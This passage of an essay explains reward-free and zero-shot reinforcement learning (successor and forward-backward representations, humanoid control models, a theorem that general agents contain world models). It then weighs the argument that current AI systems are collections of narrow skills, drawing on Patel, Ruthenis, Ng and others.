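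All these experiments also relied on tests with known answers to check whether the training had worked. With majority voting, these tests were essential because the collapse was not visible in the model's own reward.

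## Agents trained once and then given any goal

An internal drive can lead an agent to explore, but it doesn't specify what anyone else wants done. Some reinforcement learning agents first learn how their environment behaves and receive a reward function only afterwards, so they can pursue a new goal without more training. Similarly, someone who has spent a week walking around a new town without any errand can later go straight to the pharmacy or the station because she already knows the streets.

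### A table of future visits

The simplest version is the *successor representation*, an idea that goes back to work by Peter Dayan in 1993. It separates where an agent will be from what being there is worth. For each policy, the agent keeps a table M of how often it expects to visit each state from now on, with the discount factor γ shrinking later visits. The value of the policy is then M times the reward:

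$$V=\sum_{s} M(s)\,r(s)$$

Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, and at each step it can stay or advance to the next state. An agent that reaches C remains there. Let γ be 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one before. An agent that always advances is in A now, which counts as 1, in B at the next step, which counts as 0.5, and in C from then on, which counts as 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. An agent that always stays is in A at every step, which counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

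| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Value if only C pays 1 | Value if only A pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent should advance if C is rewarded and stay if A is rewarded. Changing the goal doesn't change the visits, so the agent can switch goals by multiplying the same visits by the new rewards, without any further experience. It can also handle goals that reward both. If A gives a reward of 1 and C gives 3, advancing is worth 2.5 and staying is worth 2.

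However, each row describes one policy. Suppose only B gives a reward. Advancing is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 0, so an agent with only these two rows advances through B to C. Going to B and staying there would be better, with visits of 1, 1 and 0 and a value of 1, but the agent has no row for that policy. It can't keep a row for every policy either, because 100 states with two actions each allow 2<sup>100</sup> policies. An agent that is ready for any goal therefore needs a way to find the best policy for a new reward without listing them all. It also needs to have explored enough of its environment without a reward to guide it.

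### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) solved the exploration problem for small environments. The agent first acts for a number of episodes, each H steps long, without seeing any rewards. It then loses access to the environment, is given a reward function, and has to compute a good policy from its records alone.

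An agent that explores at random can take exponentially long to reach some states. The algorithm instead takes each combination of state and time step, sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, and an ordinary planning method can use the estimates to find a policy for any reward function. The agent does learn from rewards during exploration, but the algorithm generates them automatically, without using the later tasks.

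With high probability, the resulting policies come within ε of the best possible total reward. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing how the agent handled the last. For S states and A actions, and leaving out smaller terms, the exploration takes about

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Learning a single task with a known reward takes only about SAH²/ε². Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can prepare for all rewards with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes, so not knowing the goal costs at least an extra factor of S. In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for every goal takes roughly a thousand times as much experience as learning one task. This is worthwhile only for someone who will want very many tasks. The price falls sharply if the agent has to serve only a limited number N of reward functions. *Nearly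 Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a method for this case whose cost contains the logarithm of N in place of the extra S. Even for a million goals, that logarithm is only about 14.

The guarantee requires a finite, unchanging environment whose state the agent can observe. Finite environments can still be too large. A building with 20 doors, each open or closed, has over a million states, and the square of that is about 10<sup>12</sup>. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) therefore describes states by a limited number of features instead of listing them in a table.

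The guarantee for "any reward function" is weaker than it sounds. Jin and colleagues ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, since these barely affect the total reward. That is sensible for most purposes, but suppose an engineer wants the agent to bring about a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes. If the reward for reaching it is 1, every policy, including doing nothing, comes within a millionth of the best, so a guarantee of near-optimal reward doesn't help her.

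### One representation for every reward

These agents still have to plan separately for each goal. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposes forward-backward (FB) representations, which make planning unnecessary. The method compresses each goal into a list of numbers, z, and trains one policy that takes z as an input.

Neural networks learn two functions. B turns a state into a list of numbers. F takes a state s, an action a and a goal z, and describes the future of an agent that takes action a and then pursues z. Training adjusts F and B until their product matches the table of future visits for each of many randomly chosen goals. It uses only records of which actions led to which states. When a reward function arrives, the agent computes

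$$z=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s)\,B(s)\,]$$

by averaging B over recorded states, each multiplied by its reward. In every state it then takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.

This works because the value of a policy is M times the reward, and M is F times B. Since B times the reward is z, the value is F times z, which is the quantity the agent maximises. The agent therefore takes the best action in every state, given how it will behave later. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, such a policy is optimal.

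In the three-state example, z can be the list of rewards, and F a list of expected visits. If only B gives a reward, z is (0, 1, 0). For an agent in A that pursues this goal, advancing gives visits of (1, 1, 0), and waiting one step first gives (1.5, 0.5, 0). The values are 1 and 0.5, so the agent advances and then stays in B, which is the policy that was missing from the two rows.

Touati and Ollivier prove that exact F and B yield an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. If the product of F and B is off by ε on average, the agent loses at most

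$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and an average error of 0.01, the loss is at most 3 out of a possible total reward of 100. An exact solution is guaranteed to exist only if z has about one number for every state-action pair. A shorter z loses information, and the agent treats any reward unrelated to B as zero. In experiments, the agent could still navigate over long distances, but the rewards lost local detail. The method does not solve exploration, so it needs records that cover the environment well.

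In tests on mazes, the game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm, the method compared well with methods designed for reaching target states. Its main purpose is to handle more general rewards, but for these the paper gives only illustrations.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, are more sceptical. They prove that no finite z is long enough in a continuous environment, and that whenever z is too short, there are rewards for which the agent's value estimates are arbitrarily far off. This is compatible with the earlier bound because that bound depends on an error that a short z cannot reduce to zero. Training is also circular, because F describes a policy that depends on F, and training had trouble converging in simple experiments.

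Their alternative learns to predict which states one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, will visit. Given a reward, the agent picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. This gives up the promise of optimal behaviour, but across ten simulated domains it did 24% better on average than earlier methods.

### Humanoids that take a reward as a prompt

Practical tests cover far fewer goals than "all rewards". *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for instance, uses a benchmark with four simulated bodies and 16 tasks. ("Zero-shot" means the agent attempts a new task without further training.) Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. They trained an FB model called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 24 parts, then gave it 45 reward functions for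 behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. For comparison, they trained a standard algorithm, TD3, from scratch on each reward.

Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's score on average, and a larger version reached 72%. The smaller model took about 12 seconds to compute z and perform a ten-second movement. A planner with access to the true simulator scored about 18% higher than the smaller model but took at least half an hour.

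Human judges rated Meta Motivo more favourably than its scores suggest. Fifty people compared video clips of Meta Motivo and TD3, and judged that the two systems solved the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, so a body can earn a high score with an unnatural gait.

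The natural movements came from 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. FB training on poor data tends to collapse into a few useless policies, so Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained the model to stay close to the recorded movements. The recordings contain no tasks or scores, but they influence which tasks the model can do. For example, the model struggles with movements on the ground, which are very different from anything in the recordings.

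In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) put a similar model on a real humanoid robot. A user can give it a reward, a target pose or a recorded motion, and can add two rewards together to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. Training involved no task rewards but did include fixed penalties that kept the robot within safe physical limits.

When the experimenters attached a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg, it lost its balance within five seconds. They then searched for a better z without changing the network, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds. The weight had changed the robot's dynamics but left its goal the same. Li and colleagues had tried to prepare the robot for such changes by randomly varying the masses of its parts, its centre of mass and the friction during training, but this was not enough for the one-legged pose. They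 had added this variation to the basic method, which *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as transfer restricted to changes in the reward. An agent that is ready for every goal in one environment has a limited kind of generality, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure tests an agent in environments it has never seen.

### What a general agent has to know

Jin and colleagues' agent estimates how its environment works, and an FB model learns something similar. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal representation of it.

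Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and no reward function, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other.

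In the simplest case, a goal in this setting is a condition that the agent has to meet now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of conditions or a choice between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find and alert an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

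They define a general agent by *bounded regret*. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, a general agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem states that anyone who can observe what such an agent does for different goals can work out each transition probability P with an error of at most

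$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

provided that the agent's policy is deterministic. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 at depth 10,001.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose she wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. She gives the agent the goal of turning left or right, then pulling the lever 100 times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than k times. The agent can't influence the lever, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier outcome, and its turn shows which one it chose. If it turns right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, the lever works about 70% of the time.

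Agents whose goals concern only the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from such an agent's behaviour how likely its actions are to produce each outcome, even if the agent is optimal. Its choice between two levers may show which is more likely to open a door immediately, but not whether the levers work nearly always or hardly ever.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. For random agents, the result requires a δ below one half. In the bets, an agent that chose its first turn by coin toss would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choice would give no information about the lever.

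These bets are peculiar goals. An excellent mechanic might do badly if asked to pull a lever 100 times and have it fail at least 31 times. Richens and colleagues note that the proof requires competence only at a small set of such goals. The theorem therefore depends less on generality than the paper's title suggests, and more on a skill close to estimating probabilities. Their experiment partly answers this concern. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives. It would be good to see the same result in a larger environment.

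The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even Ned Block's lookup table would contain a world model in this sense if it performed well enough on enough goals.

The theorem helps with the question of definition because Richens and colleagues define a kind of general competence using goals and probabilities of success, without a reward function. The agent receives each goal as an instruction, and the observer uses the same goal to evaluate the agent. Their definition covers only one environment, however, and they point out that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge. If a lamp and a fan always go on together, an agent may be able to do every task in the room without knowing which of them triggers the other, but it will need to know once someone rewires the lamp.

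They also conclude that an agent that learns to do a variety of training tasks well has to acquire a world model, which could in principle support tasks it never practised. Whether language models benefit in this way is a separate, empirical question. Where the world is too complicated to model in advance, an agent has to keep learning as it acts, which is consistent with Sutton and Javed's case for continual learning.

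### Goals told in words

Richens and colleagues count following instructions among their goals, since an instruction often consists of a series of things to do. But their agent receives goals in a formal language, and they refer only to states of an environment it already has to deal with. People can also learn about a new environment through words. Suppose someone hears the rules of a game she has never played. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. She notices that she wins if she leaves her opponent four matches, because whatever he takes, she can take the rest. By the same reasoning she can safely leave 8, 12, 16 or 20, so she should start by taking one. She has worked out a perfect strategy without playing the game or receiving any reward.

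Suppose the rules change so that whoever takes the last match loses. She soon sees that she should leave 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 matches and let her opponent go first. This resembles what an FB agent does when it gets a new reward, since the possible moves are the same and only the goal has changed. But an FB agent has no equivalent of her first step, when she learned both the goal and the environment from a few sentences, built a model of the game in her head and planned with it.

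A language model also receives goals, in words, and responds without any change to its weights. Zheng and colleagues compare FB methods to in-context learning because the rewards in a few example trajectories act as a prompt, and the trained agent responds with suitable behaviour. The comparison fits prompts with examples particularly well. For example, three contract clauses with their plain versions show a language model which task to do, much as a sample of states with their rewards determines which z an FB agent uses.

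For an FB agent, an explicit formula turns the examples into a goal, and a theorem guarantees the quality of the result when training is exact. Language models have no comparable guarantee. However, an FB goal has to be a reward over the states of one fixed environment, while a prompt can describe a new card game or the tax law of an invented country. The model may still misinterpret the description or perform the task badly.

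Instructions in words also leave much unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to prepare a room for a board meeting does not mention that the chairs should face the table. The assistant fills this in from what she knows about meetings. Motion-capture recordings similarly supplied missing detail for Meta Motivo when a reward for moving forward did not specify a gait. A language model has to rely on what it learned from human text and from later training on instructions.

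A language model that plays the match game perfectly may have worked out the strategy from the rules, or it may have read the solution during pretraining, since the game is old. The player in the example also relied on earlier learning, because she already knew how to count and take turns. In both cases, generality depends on how far the earlier learning applies beyond the tasks it came from, and a correct answer to one familiar puzzle is poor evidence that it applies widely.

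### A reward function used as an instruction

Meta Motivo can take a goal as a reward function after training and start to move within seconds, with no change to its weights. A critic could still say that it needs a reward for each task, but this reward only specifies the task, and a target pose can often do that instead. The original objection had force because every new task seemed to require another round of training as well as a scoring rule, whereas Meta Motivo needs only the goal.

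The goal still comes from outside. An FB policy cannot choose an action without a z. The agent can generate goals for itself, as Touati and Ollivier's does when it explores by picking a random z and pursuing it for a while. Random goals are useful for gathering experience, but they don't direct the agent to the tasks people want done.

People also choose the environment, the data and any safety penalties before training starts, and these choices limit which goals the agent can later achieve. Meta Motivo, for example, senses only its own body and cannot handle objects, so it cannot fetch a cup of tea however precisely someone specifies the reward.

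## The argument that today's AI systems are collections of narrow skills

Anyone can give a language model a goal in words, including a goal its developers never thought of. Some critics believe that the model will usually fail unless the goal is close to something its developers trained it for. On this view, a modern AI system is a very large collection of narrow skills, and it seems general only because the collection is so large. The argument runs as follows:

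1. A general intelligence can acquire new skills without anyone building a training signal for each one.
2. Current AI systems are strong mainly where developers supplied data, practice environments and rewards.
3. Elsewhere they perform much worse, except on tasks that lie between the ones their training covered.
4. Therefore, current AI systems are collections of narrow skills.

The conclusion could mean three things. It could mean that developers trained a system's skills one by one. It could mean that the system has separate internal mechanisms for separate tasks, like the apps on a phone. Or it could mean that the system fails at many tasks that a person with its other skills would find easy.

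A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A pianist may practise two hundred pieces one at a time and end up able to play almost anything at sight. A hospital is made up of specialised departments but can treat nearly every patient who comes in. A nutcracker has a single mechanism and does only one thing. Premise 2 is about how AI systems acquired their skills and premise 3 is about what they can do, so neither establishes how the skills are organised inside the systems.

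Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that some models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which is some indirect evidence about whether today's AI systems are collections of narrow skills. They see this as an admission that one set of parameters can't serve every task equally well, because training on one task can make a model worse at another. But the routing doesn't show whether the subsets correspond to anything we would call a skill, such as chess or bookkeeping. Goldfeder and colleagues also describe the human brain as "a system of systems", so separate parts would not by themselves make an AI system less general than a person.

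### Six hundred tasks in one model

An early version of the argument responded to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play many games, label images, chat and operate a robot. Critics had complained that earlier systems could each do only one thing, but Gato could do about 600 tasks, although it was generally worse at them than models built for a single purpose. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, claimed that reaching AGI from there was a matter of scale.

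O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asked how many tasks a machine would have to perform to qualify as generally intelligent, whether thousands or millions, and whether anyone could list them. The same problem arises with knowledge. If a model gets facts about the Methodist Church wrong, a few gigabytes of church documents might correct it, but someone would then have to supply documents for every other topic.

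The number of tasks a model can do is a poor test of generality, because it depends on how one counts. Playing chess as White and playing it as Black could be one task or two. A better test is whether the model can do a task that nobody prepared it for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the same test in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They held that a model trained on many tasks is still narrow if it can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind. Unlike the critics, they thought that language models already passed this test.

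### Patel's dilemma

AI companies now rely on a chain of suppliers that build practice environments, where models learn skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes this as a sign that the models lack something, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job, in which case there is no point in building these skills in beforehand, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent.

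Patel illustrates this with a conversation he had at dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model for it would be easy to train. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and next week the biologist will have some other small task. In his view, workers like her are valuable because nobody has to set up a training process for each part of their jobs.

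Patel thinks most jobs require many skills that are specific to one company and can't be taught in advance, as well as common ones such as using a browser. For the common skills, he accepts the objection that it is more efficient to teach them once, during training, than to have every copy of the model learn them again for every customer.

Another objection is that companies are building skills into their models now to create an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make machines learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem researchers have failed to solve for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's slides, so companies that teach their models to do this must expect them to go on learning poorly. This last inference is weak, because a company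 that expected a breakthrough next year would still have a reason to sell a model that can make slides this year.

The dilemma also assumes that models either learn on the job or don't. Patel expects gradual progress, with a first version soon and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years later. In his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that training in practice environments produces an agent that can work out how to approach an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks. He adds that only an agent that is already fairly competent can be sent out to work and so get the experience it needs to learn from. If that is right, then contrary to the dilemma, building in skills is worthwhile even if learning on the job is close.

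### Tasks a model can practise a thousand times

The 2026 essay also contains a better argument for premise 2. Patel asks why models have been slow to learn to use a computer the way an office worker does. Developers can easily check whether an item has been ordered or a tax return submitted, so rewards are available. He suggests that a task must also be easy to repeat. In programming, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same project and have them all try to add the same feature. But a thousand agents can't practise buying the same thing on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers first have to build replicas of such sites, which so far takes a lot of human labour.

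Patel expects AI to get good enough at programming to build the replicas itself, and its computer use to improve quickly after that. He sees no similar solution for starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to see whether it mattered.

This makes premise 2 more precise by predicting that models will be strong where results are both checkable and repeatable, and weak elsewhere. However, computer use is not a clean test of this prediction. Patel notes that models also see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

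Patel fairly describes the companies' bet, which is that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will produce a general problem-solving ability that carries over to business and politics. He calls whether this will work an open empirical question. He suspects it won't, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this remark. He probably is, because a model's trouble with long texts is weak evidence about whether practice at programming would help it run a shop.

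### Points and their neighbourhoods

Premise 3 is about how far a model's competence extends beyond its training. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng considers language models much more general than earlier programs that could only predict house prices or play Go, but far less general than people. After training on the whole public web, a model still has trouble writing in styles that many editors could manage, or using simple websites reliably. To improve it, developers gather and clean data for one domain at a time, or build simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. A typical person has read and practised far less, yet can handle a much wider range of tasks.

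Thane Ruthenis went further in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). On a map of all possible problems, with similar problems close together, human competence would cover whole regions, since anyone who can do one task can generally do others like it. Ruthenis thinks a language model's competence would cover only separate points and their immediate neighbourhoods, and that these points are the problems whose solutions appear in its training data. He says we overestimate how far a model generalises because we have a poor idea of what those data contain. He predicted that reinforcement learning would turn models into reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but would not generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to check.

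Others share Ruthenis's impression. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar ones, whereas an AI system may do very well on one problem and fail at a very similar one.

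Ruthenis's map can explain any result, which makes it hard to test. If a model solves a problem, the solution may have been somewhere in its training data, and if it fails, the solution may have been missing. A test would require problems that are certainly new and an independent measure of how close they are to old ones. Jeremy Howard and François Chollet's description of what models do as interpolation raises the same question of how to measure closeness.

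Ruthenis also points to the increasingly elaborate software that companies have built around language models to make them act as agents. He thinks that if the models had even a seed of generality, the crudest agent programs of early 2023 would have brought it out, and the more elaborate software would have been unnecessary. This inference seems hasty, because an ability can be real and still too weak to be useful without help. For example, a child may be able to cook but need supervision to bake a cake.

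Ruthenis's claim that models were still as bad at sustained work as GPT-3.5 also looks weaker now, if Patel is right about what practice environments have since achieved. Ruthenis did allow that his other predictions might fail too if AI solved mathematics. AI systems have since become much better at research mathematics, so this exception matters more now than it did in 2025.

### Knowledge and quick thinking

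Another version of the argument uses the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to reason flexibly about something new. Some forecasters think that current models have a great deal of crystallised intelligence and much less fluid intelligence.

In people, skill and the ability to learn are strongly correlated, because life is short and memory is limited. A woman who has qualified in law and medicine and learned Finnish by the age of thirty must be a fast learner. A model may pass the same examinations only because it has read more than a person could in many lifetimes and forgotten much less of it. We therefore can't infer an ability to learn from the model's skills, just as Chollet argues we can't for chess programs.

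Some people reply that the distinction is less clear than it looks. A model that has practised mathematics with rewards reasons flexibly about new mathematical problems, rather than only drawing on stored knowledge. But in subjects it hasn't practised, it may reason only as well as pretraining alone allows. On this account, models have fluid intelligence only in the subjects they were trained to reason about.

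Others think the explanation is simpler. A model struggles with a project that lasts for days because it has practised on huge numbers of short puzzles and has never done a long project. Students who have written only three-paragraph essays also struggle with their first long paper. But a student gets the idea after writing one or two, and a model would probably need far more. Both sides could agree that practice matters, but they disagree about whether a model's need for so much of it shows a lack of general ability or only a gap in its training.

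### Feedback on the job

Premise 1 would be false if it meant that a general intelligence learns without feedback, because people don't. Surgeons and plumbers train for years under supervision, and Patel mentions the common view that new employees aren't net useful for their first six months. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, who helped produce the *AI 2027* forecast, thinks that learning from rewards can be qualitatively similar to how people learn. Patel had considered whether AI systems might use people's feedback to build their own practice environments, but doubted that this would be flexible enough.

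Premise 1 is more plausible if it means that a general intelligence can learn from whatever feedback the job provides. Suppose a new technician keeps mistaking dust for macrophages, and a colleague tells her that this laboratory's stain makes dust look purple. She then makes fewer mistakes, although nobody has labelled a thousand slides for her or written a scoring rule.

A language model that can read images can use the same remark if it appears in the prompt, but it is harder for the model to retain what it learned after the session ends. Some optimists think it won't need to, because future models may be able to hold six months of work in their context. Patel doubts this because a context takes up so much memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model, each token in the context uses 320 kilobytes of temporary storage, roughly 35 million times the storage the weights have for each token of training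 text (about 0.075 bits). A context is thus a very detailed record that keeps growing, whereas people learn a job by keeping a few lessons and forgetting most of what happened.

Patel also doesn't think a model can get far by leaving itself written notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the notes to another student who has never played.

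He discusses on-policy self-distillation, a method that might move the lessons into the weights. After a week in the laboratory, a model with the whole week in its context serves as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. The student attempts the laboratory's tasks. At each token, training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's. The student should learn to treat purple dots with suspicion without memorising the week's conversations.

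This method requires no checkable result and no scoring rule for macrophages, so a system that learned this way would satisfy premise 1. But the method can preserve only what the model learned during the week. If the model misunderstood the remark about the stain, training would make the misunderstanding permanent.

More speculatively, a model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, which Patel calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if each had two hours to play, because it rehearses dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. But a laboratory is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the systems that now learn while in use do so in a far more limited way. Cursor's model for suggesting edits learns only which edits users accept, from more than 400 million requests a day.

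### One objective and many tasks

The usual reply to premise 2 is that pretraining doesn't have a separate reward for each skill. Models learned to explain jokes, summarise meeting minutes and do thousands of other things by learning to predict text. Ng likewise attributes their breadth to the variety of the public web.

A defender of premise 2 can answer that although the training objective was generic, the data covered the skills anyway, since the web contains many explained jokes and summarised meetings. This is true, and it shows that premise 2 combines two claims. Developers did select data and rewards for many of the skills that models acquired after pretraining. For skills that come from pretraining, it is more accurate to say that the data happened to include relevant material.

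Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extends his criticism of AlphaZero to language models, which depend on people for their data, architecture and well-structured problems. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt". The term fairly describes how models are made, but a skill isn't narrow just because it depends on other people's work. A student learns algebra that mathematicians developed and teachers explained to her, and she may still be able to use it on problems that none of them considered.

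Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that models are general because of what they can do with new instructions. One example is a prompt for "equiantonyms", which it defines as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". In their view, in-context learning extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe. They wrote in 2023 that the best models could competently perform almost any information task people can do, as long as it can be posed and answered in ordinary language and the performance can be measured. Johnson reports that four academics at the University of California San Diego have since argued in *Nature* that human-level general intelligence has arrived.

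Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that passing a bar exam reveals less about a model than about a person, since developers may have trained the model narrowly on that type of question.

Jina AI, a company that sells AI models, objects in a blog post that this criterion makes a model's generality depend on what its engineers failed to imagine. If an engineer had thought of equiantonyms in advance, the same model would count as less general. The objection is correct but easy to meet by asking instead whether the training included the task.

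The same post describes a model that has never come across a zebra. A user tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the model then picks out the zebras in a set of pictures. One could argue that this isn't a new task, because the model had already learned to recognise horses and stripes and to connect pictures with words. But a child who recognises her first zebra from the same description has also seen horses and stripes before. If combining familiar parts never counts as something new, then people rarely do anything new either. A more informative question would be how many parts a system can combine, and how unfamiliar the combination can be before it fails.

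### Are people collections of narrow skills?

Many replies to the argument claim that humans would fail the test too. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that human generality is an illusion. They argue that people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and hopeless at most others, but can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player of all time. A program on an ordinary computer can play far better than he does, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

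The example shows that human abilities have a low ceiling, which is different from being narrow. Evolution did not prepare anyone for chess, yet Carlsen learned it, and most people can learn to play a reasonable game. That seems to support the view that human intelligence is general.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, objected that Goldfeder and colleagues confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He claimed that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have little time and memory and can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. But nothing is general across all possible problems, as the No Free Lunch theorem suggests, so we can't use "general" in this sense to distinguish a person from a chess program.

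Goldfeder and colleagues accept this consequence and would give up the word. They propose to judge AI systems by how fast they learn new, useful tasks. But the critics think current models are weakest at this, so adopting the standard does not answer Patel. Even if the biologist is specialised, she learns to read the slides without a training pipeline.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the word "general" but treat generality as a matter of degree, with no sharp break between narrow and general systems. Like Legg and Hutter, they define it by the range of goals a system can achieve in a range of environments, but they see no neutral way to weight those goals and environments. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make.

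Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a few bizarre failures don't disprove an AI system's generality. For example, a change to a picture that is too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it, and critics have taken this as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions. Two lines of equal length can look unequal to us even after we measure them, but nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. Success at one kind of test, such as an IQ test, is also not enough to prove that a system is general.

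This reply works well against critics who list absurd mistakes, but less well against Ruthenis, who anticipated the point that people are uneven too. He claims that models, unlike people, fail at tasks very close to ones they succeed at, within the same subject. If that is generally true, models can achieve a smaller range of goals than their successes suggest, which makes them less general by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition.

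The forum post *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)* gives another reason to distrust our impressions. For most of history only people were available to work, so societies divided work into jobs that suit people. When a language model fails at such a job, we say that it lacks generality, but part of the reason it fails may be that the job was designed for people. If most workers were AI agents, work would be divided differently, and human abilities might look uneven instead.

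A commenter on the post answered that some achievements do not depend on how people organise jobs. People can build a one-gigawatt power plant without language models, but language models can't build one without people, even with robots to do the physical work. The author granted some difference in generality, but predicted that a team of models would fail mostly because they see poorly, fail to use or invent tools, and keep repeating steps that don't work. Better supporting software might substantially reduce all of these problems. Poor vision does sound like missing equipment, but repeating steps that don't work is a failure to adapt, which is what the critics complain about.

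Patel quotes a related argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who disputes the common explanation that AI is spreading slowly through the economy because new technology always takes time. Byrnes points out that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately, learning what they need as they go in workplaces designed around other people's customs. An AI with the same general ability should be able to do this too, and Patel adds that it should be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's files in minutes. The comparison is not quite fair to a language model, because an immigrant has the eyes, hands and social instincts that workplaces are designed for. But a great deal of office work is now done through text and screens, and there this difference is a much weaker excuse.

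### A pipeline that keeps adding skills

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may not matter much in practice. A company can look for valuable skills its models lack, build practice environments for them, and include those in the next round of training. If it does this for long enough, few people may care about the gaps that remain. Ng expects these piecemeal improvements, together with the limited generalisation that models already show, to keep producing rapid progress.

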